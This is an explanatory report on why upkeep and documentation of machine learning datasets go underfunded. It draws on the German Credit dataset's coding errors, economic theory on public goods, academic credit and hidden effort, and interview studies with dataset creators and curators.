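# Incentives and Funding for Maintaining and Documenting Machine Learning Datasets

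## What it takes to keep a dataset usable

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples that researchers use to train a computer program to do a task or to test how well it has learned. In a table of bank loans, each row is one example. One column holds the answer the program should predict, such as whether the borrower repaid, and each of the others holds one attribute of the borrower. Ciston's (2025) field guide to working with datasets traces their life cycle from collection through cleaning and sharing to deprecation, when someone marks the data as no longer to be used.

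A dataset can stay in use for decades. In 2026, researchers were still testing programs on records of loans that a German bank granted in the early 1970s. Over that time, links break, people find errors, the world the data describe changes, and someone has to answer users' emails. The work of dealing with all this after the first release is called dataset maintenance, or upkeep. It is part of data work, which also includes collecting, labelling, cleaning and documenting data, but not designing or training models.

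Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, write partly from experience as curators of a data repository, a service that stores datasets with their descriptions and makes them findable. They think the field has long undervalued data work and given people too little reason to do it. This complaint is common, but it leaves open how much of the problem is money. It is also unclear whether upkeep is underfunded relative to work on models, which data this affects, and, where funding isn't the answer, what has kept datasets in good order.

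### From collection to deprecation

Whoever wants the data usually pays to collect it, whether that is a research group using a grant, a company using a product's budget, or a public agency using its ordinary funds. If the records do not come with labels, they have to be added, and dataset creators often pay crowdworkers to do this as small online tasks. Collection and labelling are mostly one-off costs, although a creator who adds examples later has to pay for labelling again.

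Documentation should begin before data collection. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of the datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a document describing its operating characteristics. In their version, a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, which uses it suits and who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues concede that answering always takes time, and they want the datasheet updated whenever the dataset is, so the work recurs.

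A dataset card is the page that describes a dataset on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. It shows visitors, for instance, which languages a text collection covers and which tasks it suits. Croissant, developed under the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. With such a standard description, a researcher may be able to run an existing model on a new dataset with little or no manual work.

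At release, the creators put the files in a repository, on the code-sharing site GitHub, or on a laboratory's own web page. A repository can also issue a persistent identifier, most often a DOI (digital object identifier), which papers can cite and which leads to the dataset even if its files move. Machine learning datasets frequently lack one, according to Longjohn and colleagues. After release, storage costs money every year, very little for a small table but a lot for video.

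Corrections to a dataset can't be scheduled, because they typically start when a user notices something odd. Someone then has to check the report, fix the file and tell everyone else. Telling everyone else depends on versions, which are fixed, numbered states of a dataset that let two users know whether they used the same data. Without versions, several copies of Iris, a table of flower measurements that researchers widely use to test classification methods, were in circulation. One had a wrong petal length for the 90th flower, and another had wrong entries for the 35th and 38th. Longjohn and colleagues point out that the accuracy figures in a large number of papers on Iris are therefore not necessarily comparable.

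A dataset can also need new versions even if it had no errors when it was released. For example, a collection of street scenes for self-driving cars goes out of date as new types of vehicle appear on the roads. The cost of updating recurs for as long as anyone wants the data to stay current.

A dataset's creators or host are responsible for deprecating it. This takes ongoing work, because a notice has to stay up for as long as people look for the data. Machine learning has no standard procedure for deprecation. Some creators have removed their files without giving a reason, and published papers continue to use datasets after they have been deprecated.

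### Who does the upkeep

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) divides long-term maintenance into logistics (durable storage, stable hosting, working links) and labour (updating documentation, repairing the code that loads the files, correct­ing labels). The paper argues that both now fall entirely on the dataset's creators. Students graduate, researchers change subject and grants end, so the dataset becomes a one-time product. The community then settles on the few datasets whose institutions can afford to keep them accessible, even if others are more relevant. This is a position paper about one field, and it bases its argument on how academic work is structured, without counting cases.

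Some recent datasheets identify who will maintain the dataset. *RSVideo* (2026), a test of how well models understand remote sensing video, lists its authors as both maintainers and hosts. One named researcher at the University of Southern Denmark maintains *ChronoMedKG* (2026), a network of linked biomedical facts. He keeps it on Zenodo, a general research repository, where each release has its own frozen DOI and another DOI always leads to the latest release. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical problems about wireless communication, has an unusually definite commitment to at least three years of upkeep and at least one new version a year. These are all plans made at release, so they don't show whether the work was done. They also include little about money. In their datasheet template, Gebru and colleagues ask who funded a dataset's creation. Their maintenance questions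 ask who is "supporting/hosting/maintaining" it, how often it will be updated and what will happen to older versions, but not who will pay for its upkeep.

A dataset can remain available for download without anyone maintaining it. The operators of two popular repositories, Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as providing infrastructure and do not review the data they store, so errors can remain in the stored files for decades.

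Documentation can fail even when a dataset's files are still available and its data unchanged, as happened with the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset. It records blood tests and alcohol consumption for a group of people, and the intended task is to predict how much each person drinks. The last column only marks which rows to use for training and which for testing. The description did not make that clear, and in many highly cited papers, researchers mistook the column for the answer and trained their programs to predict it. The description lacked only a few sentences, which would have taken little work to write in the year of release.

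### Open data and private data

The datasets discussed so far are open, meaning anyone may download them. Thousands of people benefit from them without paying, while the creator or host pays for their upkeep. By contrast, when a company keeps a dataset private for its own products, bad labels hurt those products and the company gains from fixing them. It can therefore pay for upkeep out of the product's budget and assign the work to an employee.

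Outsiders see little of how companies maintain their datasets. Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies and reported that many teams already had sophisticated processes for creating, distributing and maintaining datasets, but they gave no spending figures. They also noted that a datasheet may expose its owner to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, which gives companies a reason not to publish one. The claim that data in general is underfunded therefore rests mostly on evidence from open data and may not hold for private data.

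Hewlett Packard Labs maintains *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), an open benchmark for distributing computing work among data centres, and aims to update its price data every year. The company pays for recurring work that outsiders can use, but such an arrangement depends on the company continuing to see a reason for it.

### The German Credit dataset

The loans from the 1970s make a good test case because researchers have reconstructed almost the whole history of the dataset. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) wrote a datasheet for it nearly half a century later, in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The dataset describes 1,000 people who took out loans from a bank in southern Germany, most likely Hypo Bank, between 1973 and 1975. Twenty attributes cover their finances and personal circumstances, and the label records whether they paid every instalment on time. Walter Häußler, who worked at the bank,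 used the records in his doctoral research in the late 1970s. Hans Hofmann of the University of Hamburg then presumably gave them to Statlog, a European research project, and someone at Strathclyde University passed them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository made *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) public on 16 November 1994. The files hold codes instead of words, so users need a code table to interpret them, and the table was wrong for eight of the variables. In the housing column, the code listed as "own" actually means "rent". The errors in credit history are worse. Code 4 is listed as a "critical account" but marks customers who had duly repaid all their loans at the bank, while code 0 is listed as a clean record but marks late payment. The coding for foreign workers is reversed, so fewer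 than 5 per cent of the borrowers appear to be German.

How a dataset's values are labelled doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know which of two algorithms predicts better, as Fabris and colleagues acknowledge, because the program receives the same numbers either way. But it matters to anyone who wants to explain a prediction, and most of all to research on fairness, which asks whether a program treats groups of people differently. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 35 used German Credit, making it the third most used dataset. Many of these studies take the borrower's sex from a column that combines sex with marital status. One code covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the sex of those borrowers.

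Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, tracked down the older German papers that describe the data's origins and built a correct code table from them. In November 2019 she donated the result as a new dataset, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), whose description warns of "severe errors in the coding information" of the old one. Payment for each task, as far as anyone has recorded it, looks like this:

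| Task | Who did it | Who paid | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling, 1973–75 | Bank clerks, in the course of lending | The bank | Once |
| Selecting the 1,000 records | Probably Häußler | Presumably the bank | Once |
| Passing the data on, by 1994 | Hofmann, Statlog, Strathclyde University | Not recorded; presumably universities and the project | Once |
| Hosting, since 1994 | UCI repository | The university and outside grants | Every year |
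| Tracing the errors and correcting them, 2019 | Grömping | No funder named; her university published the report | Once |
| Moving users to the corrected data | No one in particular | No one | Continuing |

The case went wrong in the last row. R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}*, the help page for a dataset in a package for the statistical language R, describes data that the package's maintainers have corrected as Grömping proposed. But the 1994 entry still displays the faulty code table, and its description does not mention the new dataset. The two datasets have separate DOIs, so readers who follow the 1994 entry's DOI will still reach the wrong table. The repository also cannot correct copies held elsewhere. OpenML, another repository, lists as active a copy from 2014 under the name of Hofmann (2014), the original donor, who retired in 2008.

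So new research still uses the old codes. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), which uses a version from the data-sharing site Kaggle, reports 690 men and 310 women. The corrected table puts exactly 31 per cent of borrowers under the code that mixes single men with married, separated and divorced women. The match strongly suggests that the 310 "women" are this mixed group. If so, the 690 "men" include all 92 of the single women, whom the old table lists as married or widowed men. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the leading conference on fairness in computing, likewise derives gender from the combined column of the 1994 entry. By then, the correction had been free to download from the same repository for more than six years. These examples don't show how common the problem is, and some researchers have surely switched to the corrected version.

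## Economic theory: why upkeep goes unpaid

Fairness research would be better if everyone used Grömping's correction of the German Credit dataset, but nobody gains enough to do the work of moving other users to it. Economic theory has three explanations for why such work goes undone. The benefits of upkeep fall to many people who don't pay for it, research careers depend on new work, and whoever pays for careful data work can't easily see whether it was careful. The explanations differ on which datasets people will neglect and what would help.

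### Many users and no payer

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. An open dataset fits this definition well, since downloading the files doesn't use them up.

Suppose a dataset costs 60,000 a year to maintain and has 500 users. The upkeep is worth 2,000 a year to each of 50 heavy users and 100 a year to each of the other 450. Its total value is 100,000 plus 45,000, or 145,000, more than twice the cost. But no single user will pay 60,000 for a benefit of at most 2,000, so the steward needs some other way to raise the money.

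| Source of money | Amount raised | Who benefits | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user pays for everything | 0 | Nobody, as no upkeep happens | 0 |
| Fee of 100 | 50,000 | Nobody, as the money falls 10,000 short | 0 |
| Fee of 1,200 | 60,000 | 50 heavy users | 40,000 |
| Grant | 60,000 | All 500 users | 85,000 |

The fee of 1,200 covers the cost but excludes 450 people, who lose a combined 45,000 of value even though serving them would cost almost nothing. A steward who knew what the data was worth to each user could cover the cost without excluding anyone by charging each user about 41 per cent of that value (828 for a heavy user and 41 for a light one). But users who know that their fee depends on the value they report have a reason to understate it.

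The 50 heavy users could also agree to pay 1,200 each and leave the dataset open, which would leave each of them 800 ahead. But if one dropped out, the other 49 could still cover the cost at about 1,224 each, and the one who left would get the full 2,000 benefit without paying. All 50 therefore have an incentive to drop out. They can remove it by agreeing that upkeep goes ahead only if everyone pays, which is feasible for 50 organisations that know each other but much harder for thousands of anonymous downloaders.

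In practice a steward also has to decide how much upkeep to do. The rule for this is the Samuelson condition, named after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published the mathematics in 1954 and traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. It tells the steward to keep adding upkeep until the benefit of a little more, summed over all users, equals its cost:

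MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to user 1, meaning what a little more upkeep is worth to that user in money, and MC is the marginal cost of providing it. The benefits are added together because many people can use the same dataset at once, whereas a sandwich benefits only the person who eats it. Suppose a second corrected release each year would cost 10,000 and be worth 300 to each heavy user. Those benefits add up to 15,000, which is more than the cost, so the steward should produce it. If a third release at the same cost would be worth only 150 to each of them, the total is 7,500 and the steward should stop at two. Users who each compared the cost with only their own benefit would not pay for any releases.

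This argument's weak point is that few datasets are pure public goods. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan called the standard definition "highly restrictive" because it requires that a good be equally available to everyone and that extra users cost nothing. Answering users' questions takes up a steward's time, and a steward can put the files behind a login. With a login in place, the fee of 1,200 pays for upkeep without any grant. The theory therefore predicts only that a dataset with many small users will tend to be either open and short of money or funded and closed to some people who would have gained from it.

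Restricting access to a benchmark, a dataset on which researchers compare their methods, does more harm than the table shows. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) point out that each additional user makes a benchmark more valuable to the others, who gain another result to compare with their own. A fee that drove away 450 users would therefore also make the benchmark less valuable to the 50 who paid.

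The public-goods argument doesn't explain why researchers regularly release new datasets but neglect the upkeep of old ones. A new open dataset is as much a public good as a corrected old one, so creation should be as neglected as upkeep. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found 4,384 datasets in Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers compiled.

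### Credit for new papers

One likely reason upkeep is neglected is that it earns researchers less academic credit than creating a dataset. A new dataset comes with a paper that everyone who uses the data can cite. A correction seldom leads to its own paper, and people who use the corrected files can go on citing the original. If hiring and promotion depend on publications and citations, someone who spends a month tracing errors loses a month of work on the next paper and gets little career benefit in return. Researchers who choose work partly to advance their careers would therefore create datasets and then neglect them, even where creation and upkeep require the same resources and benefit the same people.

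Hutchinson and colleagues explain the neglect by comparing datasets to infrastructure. People take a data centre for granted until it fails, and successful maintenance often has no visible result. Machine learning prizes and conferences focus on new algorithms, while researchers come to see the benchmarks they use as fixed objects that need no explanation. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people document datasets poorly because they value them little, and then value them even less because poor documentation hides the work behind them. They add that money for creating infrastructure is often easier to find than money for maintaining it, and that volunteers can't be expected to fill the gap.

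Hutchinson and colleagues' remedy is a written maintenance plan, made before collecting any data. It covers fixing errors, adapting the data as the world changes and preventing future problems, and it involves a maintainer and a funder, among others. They conclude that creators who can't afford to maintain a dataset, and can't accept the risks of neglecting it, "can't afford to create it". Their argument is an analogy with software engineering. It is plausible, but they don't compare actual budgets for creation and maintenance.

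The credit a dataset can bring depends on how many people use it, and use is very unequal. Koch and colleagues measured this inequality within each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, with a correction for small numbers of datasets. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had reached 0.60, which is the coefficient for five datasets with 56, 22, 12, 6 and 4 uses. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though concentration grew less in research on language. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

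These figures suggest that the creator of a new dataset can expect few users, and so little credit for maintaining it. The field could cover most of its use by maintaining a small number of datasets well, so upkeep may cost less than a catalogue of thousands would suggest. Because the twelve institutions are mostly rich, lack of money would be a poor excuse if their datasets were badly maintained, but Koch and colleagues didn't examine whether they were. They also think some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to study a benchmark closely before they can agree that it measures progress.

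Prizes for new datasets don't necessarily change this. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) traced the use of 172 datasets in 204 papers on how students learn. Two winners of a dataset prize appeared six times each, but another winner appeared only once. A prize given at release rewards creating the dataset, and the winner keeps it even if no one maintains the data. The same is true of publication in venues for dataset papers, such as the datasets track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

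A popular dataset brings its creators citations for years, so they should want to keep it usable. This is the best reply to the credit argument, and it probably holds where users would otherwise leave. But German Credit kept its users for decades with a wrong code table, so people may keep citing a dataset even when its quality is poor. Creators who care only about citations may even do best to leave a known error alone, because a correction can make a benchmark less appealing when results on the new version are no longer comparable with published results on the old one.

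Several proposals are meant to change what earns credit. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to give every dataset a ready-made citation with its DOI and to count citations, views and downloads, partly so that funders can see what their money achieved. This would reward the creators of useful data, but the credit would depend on use, which is also the weakness of paper citations. It would help Grömping only if users found her version and cited it instead of the old one.

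In biology, a workshop of 45 specialists in image data came closer to rewarding upkeep. *MIFA* (Zulueta-Coarasa, Jug and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's recommendation that each dataset list the people who created or curated its annotations, with contact details such as an ORCID iD, a permanent identifier for a researcher. Each new version should describe what changed, point to the previous version and preserve the original annotators' credit. Someone who repairs labels could then join the list without displacing anyone already on it.

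In *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, a paper on laboratories where AI chooses the next experiment, Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) suggest two ways to reward data work. One is a "d-index" for data, modelled on the h-index that summarises a researcher's citations. The other is regular, automatically produced papers that list everyone who recently contributed to a public database. The contributor papers look more useful for upkeep, because someone who fixed records in the spring would have a publication by the summer. They admit that these rewards only convert data work into measures that are already imperfect. Where rewards fail, they want journals and funders to require good data practice, and they warn that the data plans funders already ask for are useless unless enforced.

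### Paying for care that nobody can see

Money and credit don't guarantee careful work. Suppose a steward has the budget to hire people to check the labels in a dataset. The steward can't see how much effort they put in, and an annotator who studied a label for five minutes may hand in the same answer as one who clicked "accept" at once. The natural solution, a bonus for every correct label, works badly when an AI system has already suggested a label and is usually right.

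Let *c* be what it costs the annotator, in time and trouble, to check one label. Let *e* be the share of AI suggestions that are wrong and *b* the bonus for a correct label. Assume that a check always finds the error and that the annotator cares only about money. An annotator who checks earns *b* − *c* per label. One who accepts every suggestion makes no effort and earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, which averages *b*(1 − *e*). Checking is worth it only if

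*b* − *c* ≥ *b*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *b* ≥ *c*/*e*.

With *c* = 1 and an AI that errs on a fifth of the labels, the bonus must be at least 5. If a better AI errs on one label in a hundred, the bonus must be at least 100. The steward has to pay it on every correct label, including those the AI got right. For 100 labels, the steward therefore pays 10,000 to correct one error, although the annotator's effort was worth only 100. Verifying a random tenth of the labels doesn't lower the total, because the bonus on each verified label then has to be ten times as large.

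The same reasoning applies to upkeep even without AI. Someone checking an old dataset sees the existing label instead of an AI suggestion, and the cleaner the data already is, the less they gain by looking closely.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, firms may respond by delaying better AI, trusting the AI and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Cachon said that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", as reported in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. The research summary also notes that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. In the example, if the AI errs on 1 per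 cent of labels but all its errors fall in a known twentieth of the dataset, its error rate there is 20 per cent, and a bonus of 5 on those labels is enough.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended the result and proposed a way round it. They prove that a fixed bonus per correct label has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. They also prove that the required pay still grows as *e* falls under any rule that bases pay only on which of the final labels are correct. This covers bonuses for high overall accuracy, agreement with other annotators and the common practice of mixing in questions with known answers, since the AI will get most of those right too. However, the proven minimum for these rules grows much more slowly. If annotators are indifferent to risk, it rises with the logarithm of 1/*e*, which nearly triples when the error rate falls from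 20 per cent to 1 per cent, while 1/*e* itself rises twentyfold. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a well-designed rule that is affordable at realistic error rates. The model also assumes that annotators can't be fined.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose. In a random share ρ of the tasks, the system shows the annotator a suggestion that the steward knows to be wrong, and the annotator earns a bonus *b* only for correcting one of these "sentinels". Checking is worthwhile if the expected bonus per task, ρ*b*, is at least the cost of checking, *c*. If one task in twenty is a sentinel and *c* = 1, a bonus of 20 is enough. The bonuses then average 1 per task, however accurate the AI becomes. The steward also has to pay for preparing the sentinels, which yield no new labels. The wrong suggestions can come from altering the AI's output or from a stock of its past mistakes.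 Yin and colleagues argue that annotators would struggle to recognise a sentinel without doing the checking the steward wants.

They combined the scheme with a method for choosing which items to label, and tested it on data from an American opinion survey and on protein data. The budget needed for a given precision fell by about 80 per cent on the survey data and 70 per cent on the protein data. But the annotators were simulated, and their effort followed the model's formula, so these are the savings to expect if people behave as the theory assumes.

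There is some evidence that they do, at least in part. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which an annotator who simply accepted them would not do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used an AI reviewer to check drafts written by another AI. In 96 per cent of reviews, the reviewer looked up either every relevant line or none, and it switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2 and 5 per cent. The formula implies that kind of threshold, though this reviewer was a program and not a paid worker.

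Annotators have access to AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They relied mostly on signs that were matters of judgement, such as a style that sounded like AI, so the true share could be higher or lower. When workers bring their own AI, the steward can't plant errors in its suggestions and has to look for items the AI gets wrong, which may be an unrepresentative sample.

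*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to score workers in this situation without knowing the correct answers. The buyer runs a language model on some of the same items and groups those to which it gave the same label. Within a group, a worker gains a point when their label matches a colleague's label for the same item, and loses one when it matches that colleague's label for a different item. Someone who copies the model matches about equally often in both cases and scores near zero, while people who use their own judgement score higher. The method did well against simulated workers who copied the model or answered at random. Zhang and colleagues caution that catching workers who form their own judgement and then blend it with the model's answer may take many verified labels.

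A simpler objection to the paradox is that the steward could pay for corrections instead of correct labels. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a bounty of 100 for each confirmed correction makes checking worthwhile and costs the steward an average of 1 per label, the same as the cost of the effort. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' theorem, because the bounty depends on whether the original label was wrong as well as on whether the final one is right. In practice, though, someone qualified has to confirm each correction, a checker's income becomes erratic, and the bounty has to rise as the dataset gets cleaner. Hidden effort is therefore a good reason to expect badly designed pay to fail, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can buy careful upkeep.

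### When the payer keeps the gain

Datasets can still be maintained when one user benefits enough to pay for all the upkeep. If the example included a company whose product depends on the dataset, and upkeep were worth 80,000 a year to it, the company would pay the whole 60,000 and still gain 20,000, even if 500 other people used the result free. Credit would also matter less, since a salaried employee can do work that would never earn a citation.

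This is the strongest case against a general claim of underfunding, and some evidence supports it. Hutchinson and colleagues think that stable hosting is less of a problem in companies with mature data systems than for research datasets, many of which sit on personal web pages. Organisations also pay for data when they have a strong interest in that kind of data. In Koch and colleagues' figures, four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had been funded exclusively by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

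However, companies pay for the upkeep that serves their own interests. The company in the example will buy a second release only if it is worth 10,000 to the company itself, whatever it is worth to everyone else. It has little reason to write documentation for strangers or to protect the people its data describes. MS-Celeb-1M, one of the four face datasets, was withdrawn after a controversy over privacy. A small public-goods problem can also arise within a company. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that firms credit the product, which they can measure in clicks and views, but find it hard to value improvements to shared infrastructure. If ten product teams use one dataset, each may hope that another will fix it. Unlike scattered researchers, though, the teams have a manager who can make them share the cost.

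### What the theories predict

Each explanation would leave a different pattern in the evidence on actual datasets:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | Upkeep is worst for open datasets with many small users, and better where a grant, a membership scheme or one large user pays | Many such datasets stay in good order for years with no funder |
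| Credit | Work on a dataset drops sharply once its paper is out, even at rich institutions, but continues where maintaining it is someone's job | Creators maintain their data steadily without pay or publications |
| Hidden quality | Checkers try less as errors get rarer, and creators give token answers to documentation questions that nobody verifies | Effort and honesty hold up without any checks |
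| Captured gain | Companies keep the data behind their own products in better order than comparable open data | Companies neglect such data despite clear losses |

Practitioners' accounts of their incentives are relevant to all four rows, but they can't easily distinguish a lack of money from a lack of credit, since most academics lack both. A grant for upkeep that brings no publications would be a better test. If money is the main obstacle, the upkeep should get done while the grant lasts and stop when it ends. If credit is the main obstacle, grant holders will gradually shift to building new datasets unless the grant's terms prevent it.

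## Interviews with people who build and curate datasets

Seven studies published between 2021 and 2026 report 172 interviews with people who create, curate or use data for machine learning. These people can describe what got in the way of maintaining a dataset, but most of the questions were about building and using data, so maintenance often came up only in passing.

### Data cascades

The largest of the seven studies, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), is about AI in fields where mistakes can seriously hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, who worked at Google, held interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 people who build such systems. More than half of the interviewees worked at startups, and only nine at universities.

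Sambasivan and colleagues introduced the term data cascade for a chain of harmful later effects that starts with neglected data quality early in a project. Of the 53 interviewees, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a project. There were four types. The numbers of people in this table follow from the published percentages, and one person could report several types:

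| Type of cascade | How it typically starts | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | A team trains on clean data, then equipment, surroundings or people's behaviour change | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Developers decide what the data means without experts in the subject | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
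| Conflicting rewards | The people collecting the data gain nothing from doing it well | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | Someone passes data on without crucial details | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Cascades caused by the physical world are the closest to a maintenance problem, because the data may have been fine when the team collected it. In one Indian road safety project, the weather could shift a camera slightly, and the model would then fail to detect traffic violations. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use. A three-year grant could therefore end before anyone noticed the problem.

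A wildlife project in India shows how a cascade develops. The developers built a model to predict where poachers would strike, using data on earlier attacks. Once it was in use, patrollers told them that the predicted locations were wrong. Together they found that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers were already short of resources, so following the model could have sent too many of them to some areas and left others unprotected. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the gap, because developers usually test a model on a portion of the same data, which would have lacked the same attacks. Sambasivan and colleagues describe the harm to wildlife as a risk, so it isn't clear whether the model increased poaching.

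An American medical robotics project lost four months of data collection because of poor documentation. The data lacked descriptions, and collaborators changed its structure without understanding the context. An aquaculture team with a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean planned how to curate the data and took detailed field notes. When a problem appeared later, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped them diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset.

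Interviewees said their field neglects data largely because of what it rewards. Work on models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling, especially in India and Africa, and some developers tuned their models to impress clients in demonstrations.

The nurses, patrollers and farmers often collected the data on top of their normal work, without adequate extra pay. One startup founder recalled a community health worker who stopped making an effort because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way. More money didn't reliably help. Some field workers made up data when they were paid per task, and others did so when they got nothing extra. High payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind, which skewed the data. This fits the theory that it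 is hard to pay for careful work when the buyer can't observe how carefully it is done.

The 92 per cent figure is a share of interviewees, not of projects. The interviewees had worked in AI for more than four years on average. Someone who had worked on ten projects, each with a 22 per cent chance of a cascade, would have a 92 per cent chance of experiencing at least one. The figure is therefore compatible with most projects having no cascade. It may also be high because the definition of a cascade is broad, the interviewers asked specifically about data problems, and people who had experienced a cascade may have been keener to take part.

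Sambasivan and colleagues also had no comparison group. They didn't interview people in lower-stakes fields, or measure how often bad code or a poor choice of model causes similar damage. The regional differences are based on very few people; for instance, two Americans and five Africans reported documentation cascades. The study is good evidence that cascades happen and of how they unfold, but weak evidence of how common they are. Since 74 per cent of the interviewees had collected data from scratch, we learn more from the study about the harm of neglecting a project's own data than about who maintains shared datasets.

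### Creators of well-known datasets

For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford contacted 47 creators of some of the most cited open datasets and, between July and September 2022, interviewed the 18 who agreed. Twelve had been working at universities when they made their datasets. The datasets included GLUE (tests of language understanding), MovieLens (film ratings) and LAION-5B (5.85 billion images paired with text).

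Orr and Crawford distilled the creators' advice into seven recommendations:

1. Collect varied data and audit it thoroughly.
2. Check, clean and curate the data.
3. Start early and expect to revise.
4. Document the dataset openly, including its limitations, and keep doing so after release.
5. Design it for particular users and try to prevent harmful uses.
6. Deal with privacy and consent.
7. Make the dataset you need instead of relying on whatever data you can find.

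The advice to expect revisions came from experience. Jose Camacho-Collados, who worked on two language datasets, said that a first version has "almost zero chance" of being the final one. WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, prepared for this by releasing the code that builds the dataset. When the team found an error, they could run the code again to regenerate the dataset. Corrections take much less work this way, though it wouldn't work as well for a dataset that depends on thousands of human judgements.

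Honest documentation can also hurt a creator's career. Amir Zamir, who worked on two image and video datasets, described a perception that papers that disclose a dataset's flaws are rejected more often, because reviewers copy the limitations into their reviews. If that is right, the most careful authors would not only get no credit for documentation but also lose credit they could otherwise have had. Orr and Crawford didn't check this against actual reviews.

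Zamir also observed that creators rarely retire a dataset voluntarily, and when they do, it is mostly because of copyright problems or inappropriate content. He suggested putting notices on download pages about newly discovered limitations and better alternatives. It would take a few minutes to write such a notice for the 1994 German Credit page, directing users to Grömping's corrected version.

Even protecting the credit for a dataset can take continuing work. GLUE combines several older datasets, and its creators asked users to cite the original papers. When they noticed a paper that hadn't, they tried to contact its authors. When a volunteer uploaded Camacho-Collados's TweetEval to Hugging Face, the names of the original creators were lost.

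The last recommendation, to make the dataset you need, is in tension with the others. A dataset made for a specific purpose often suits it better than an existing one. But every new dataset that other people adopt needs someone to maintain it, and researchers already concentrate on a few datasets. If more people followed this advice without planning for upkeep, the field would have more neglected datasets.

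Orr and Crawford note that they chose mostly highly cited datasets from Western institutions. Their interviewees had probably received more credit for data than almost anyone else in the field, yet several still thought data work was undervalued. Some didn't think of themselves as dataset people and saw the work as a menial first step towards a new model. The sample leaves out people who created datasets nobody used, and those creators may have had even less reason to maintain them.

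### Broken links, unknown users and money

Less famous curators describe more of the practical problems after release. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) contacted 204 people and interviewed 30 of them between November 2023 and March 2024. Each interviewee had curated at least one dataset meant to be fair, and defined "fair" for themselves. Their definitions covered diverse content, decent pay and recognition for the people involved, and open access. The taxonomy sorts the challenges by phase of a dataset's life, from setting requirements to maintenance, and by level, from the individual curator to society.

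Some curators store only the web addresses of images to avoid breaching copyright, which creates a maintenance problem when the links break. Someone has to notice the missing images and find replacements that preserve the dataset's original balance. Even if nobody edits the dataset, it becomes less fair when images from one country disappear faster than the rest.

Curators also struggle to find out who uses their data. Citations are unreliable evidence of use, since an author may cite a paper for its ideas without using the dataset. One curator discovered a misuse only because a researcher wrote to ask about confusing results.

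Creators of newer datasets have the same difficulty. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). These benchmarks test models for behaviour such as toxic or biased output. One developer had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether anyone had adopted it. A steward in that position can't tell a funder who would suffer if the upkeep stopped, and doesn't know whom to notify about a correction.

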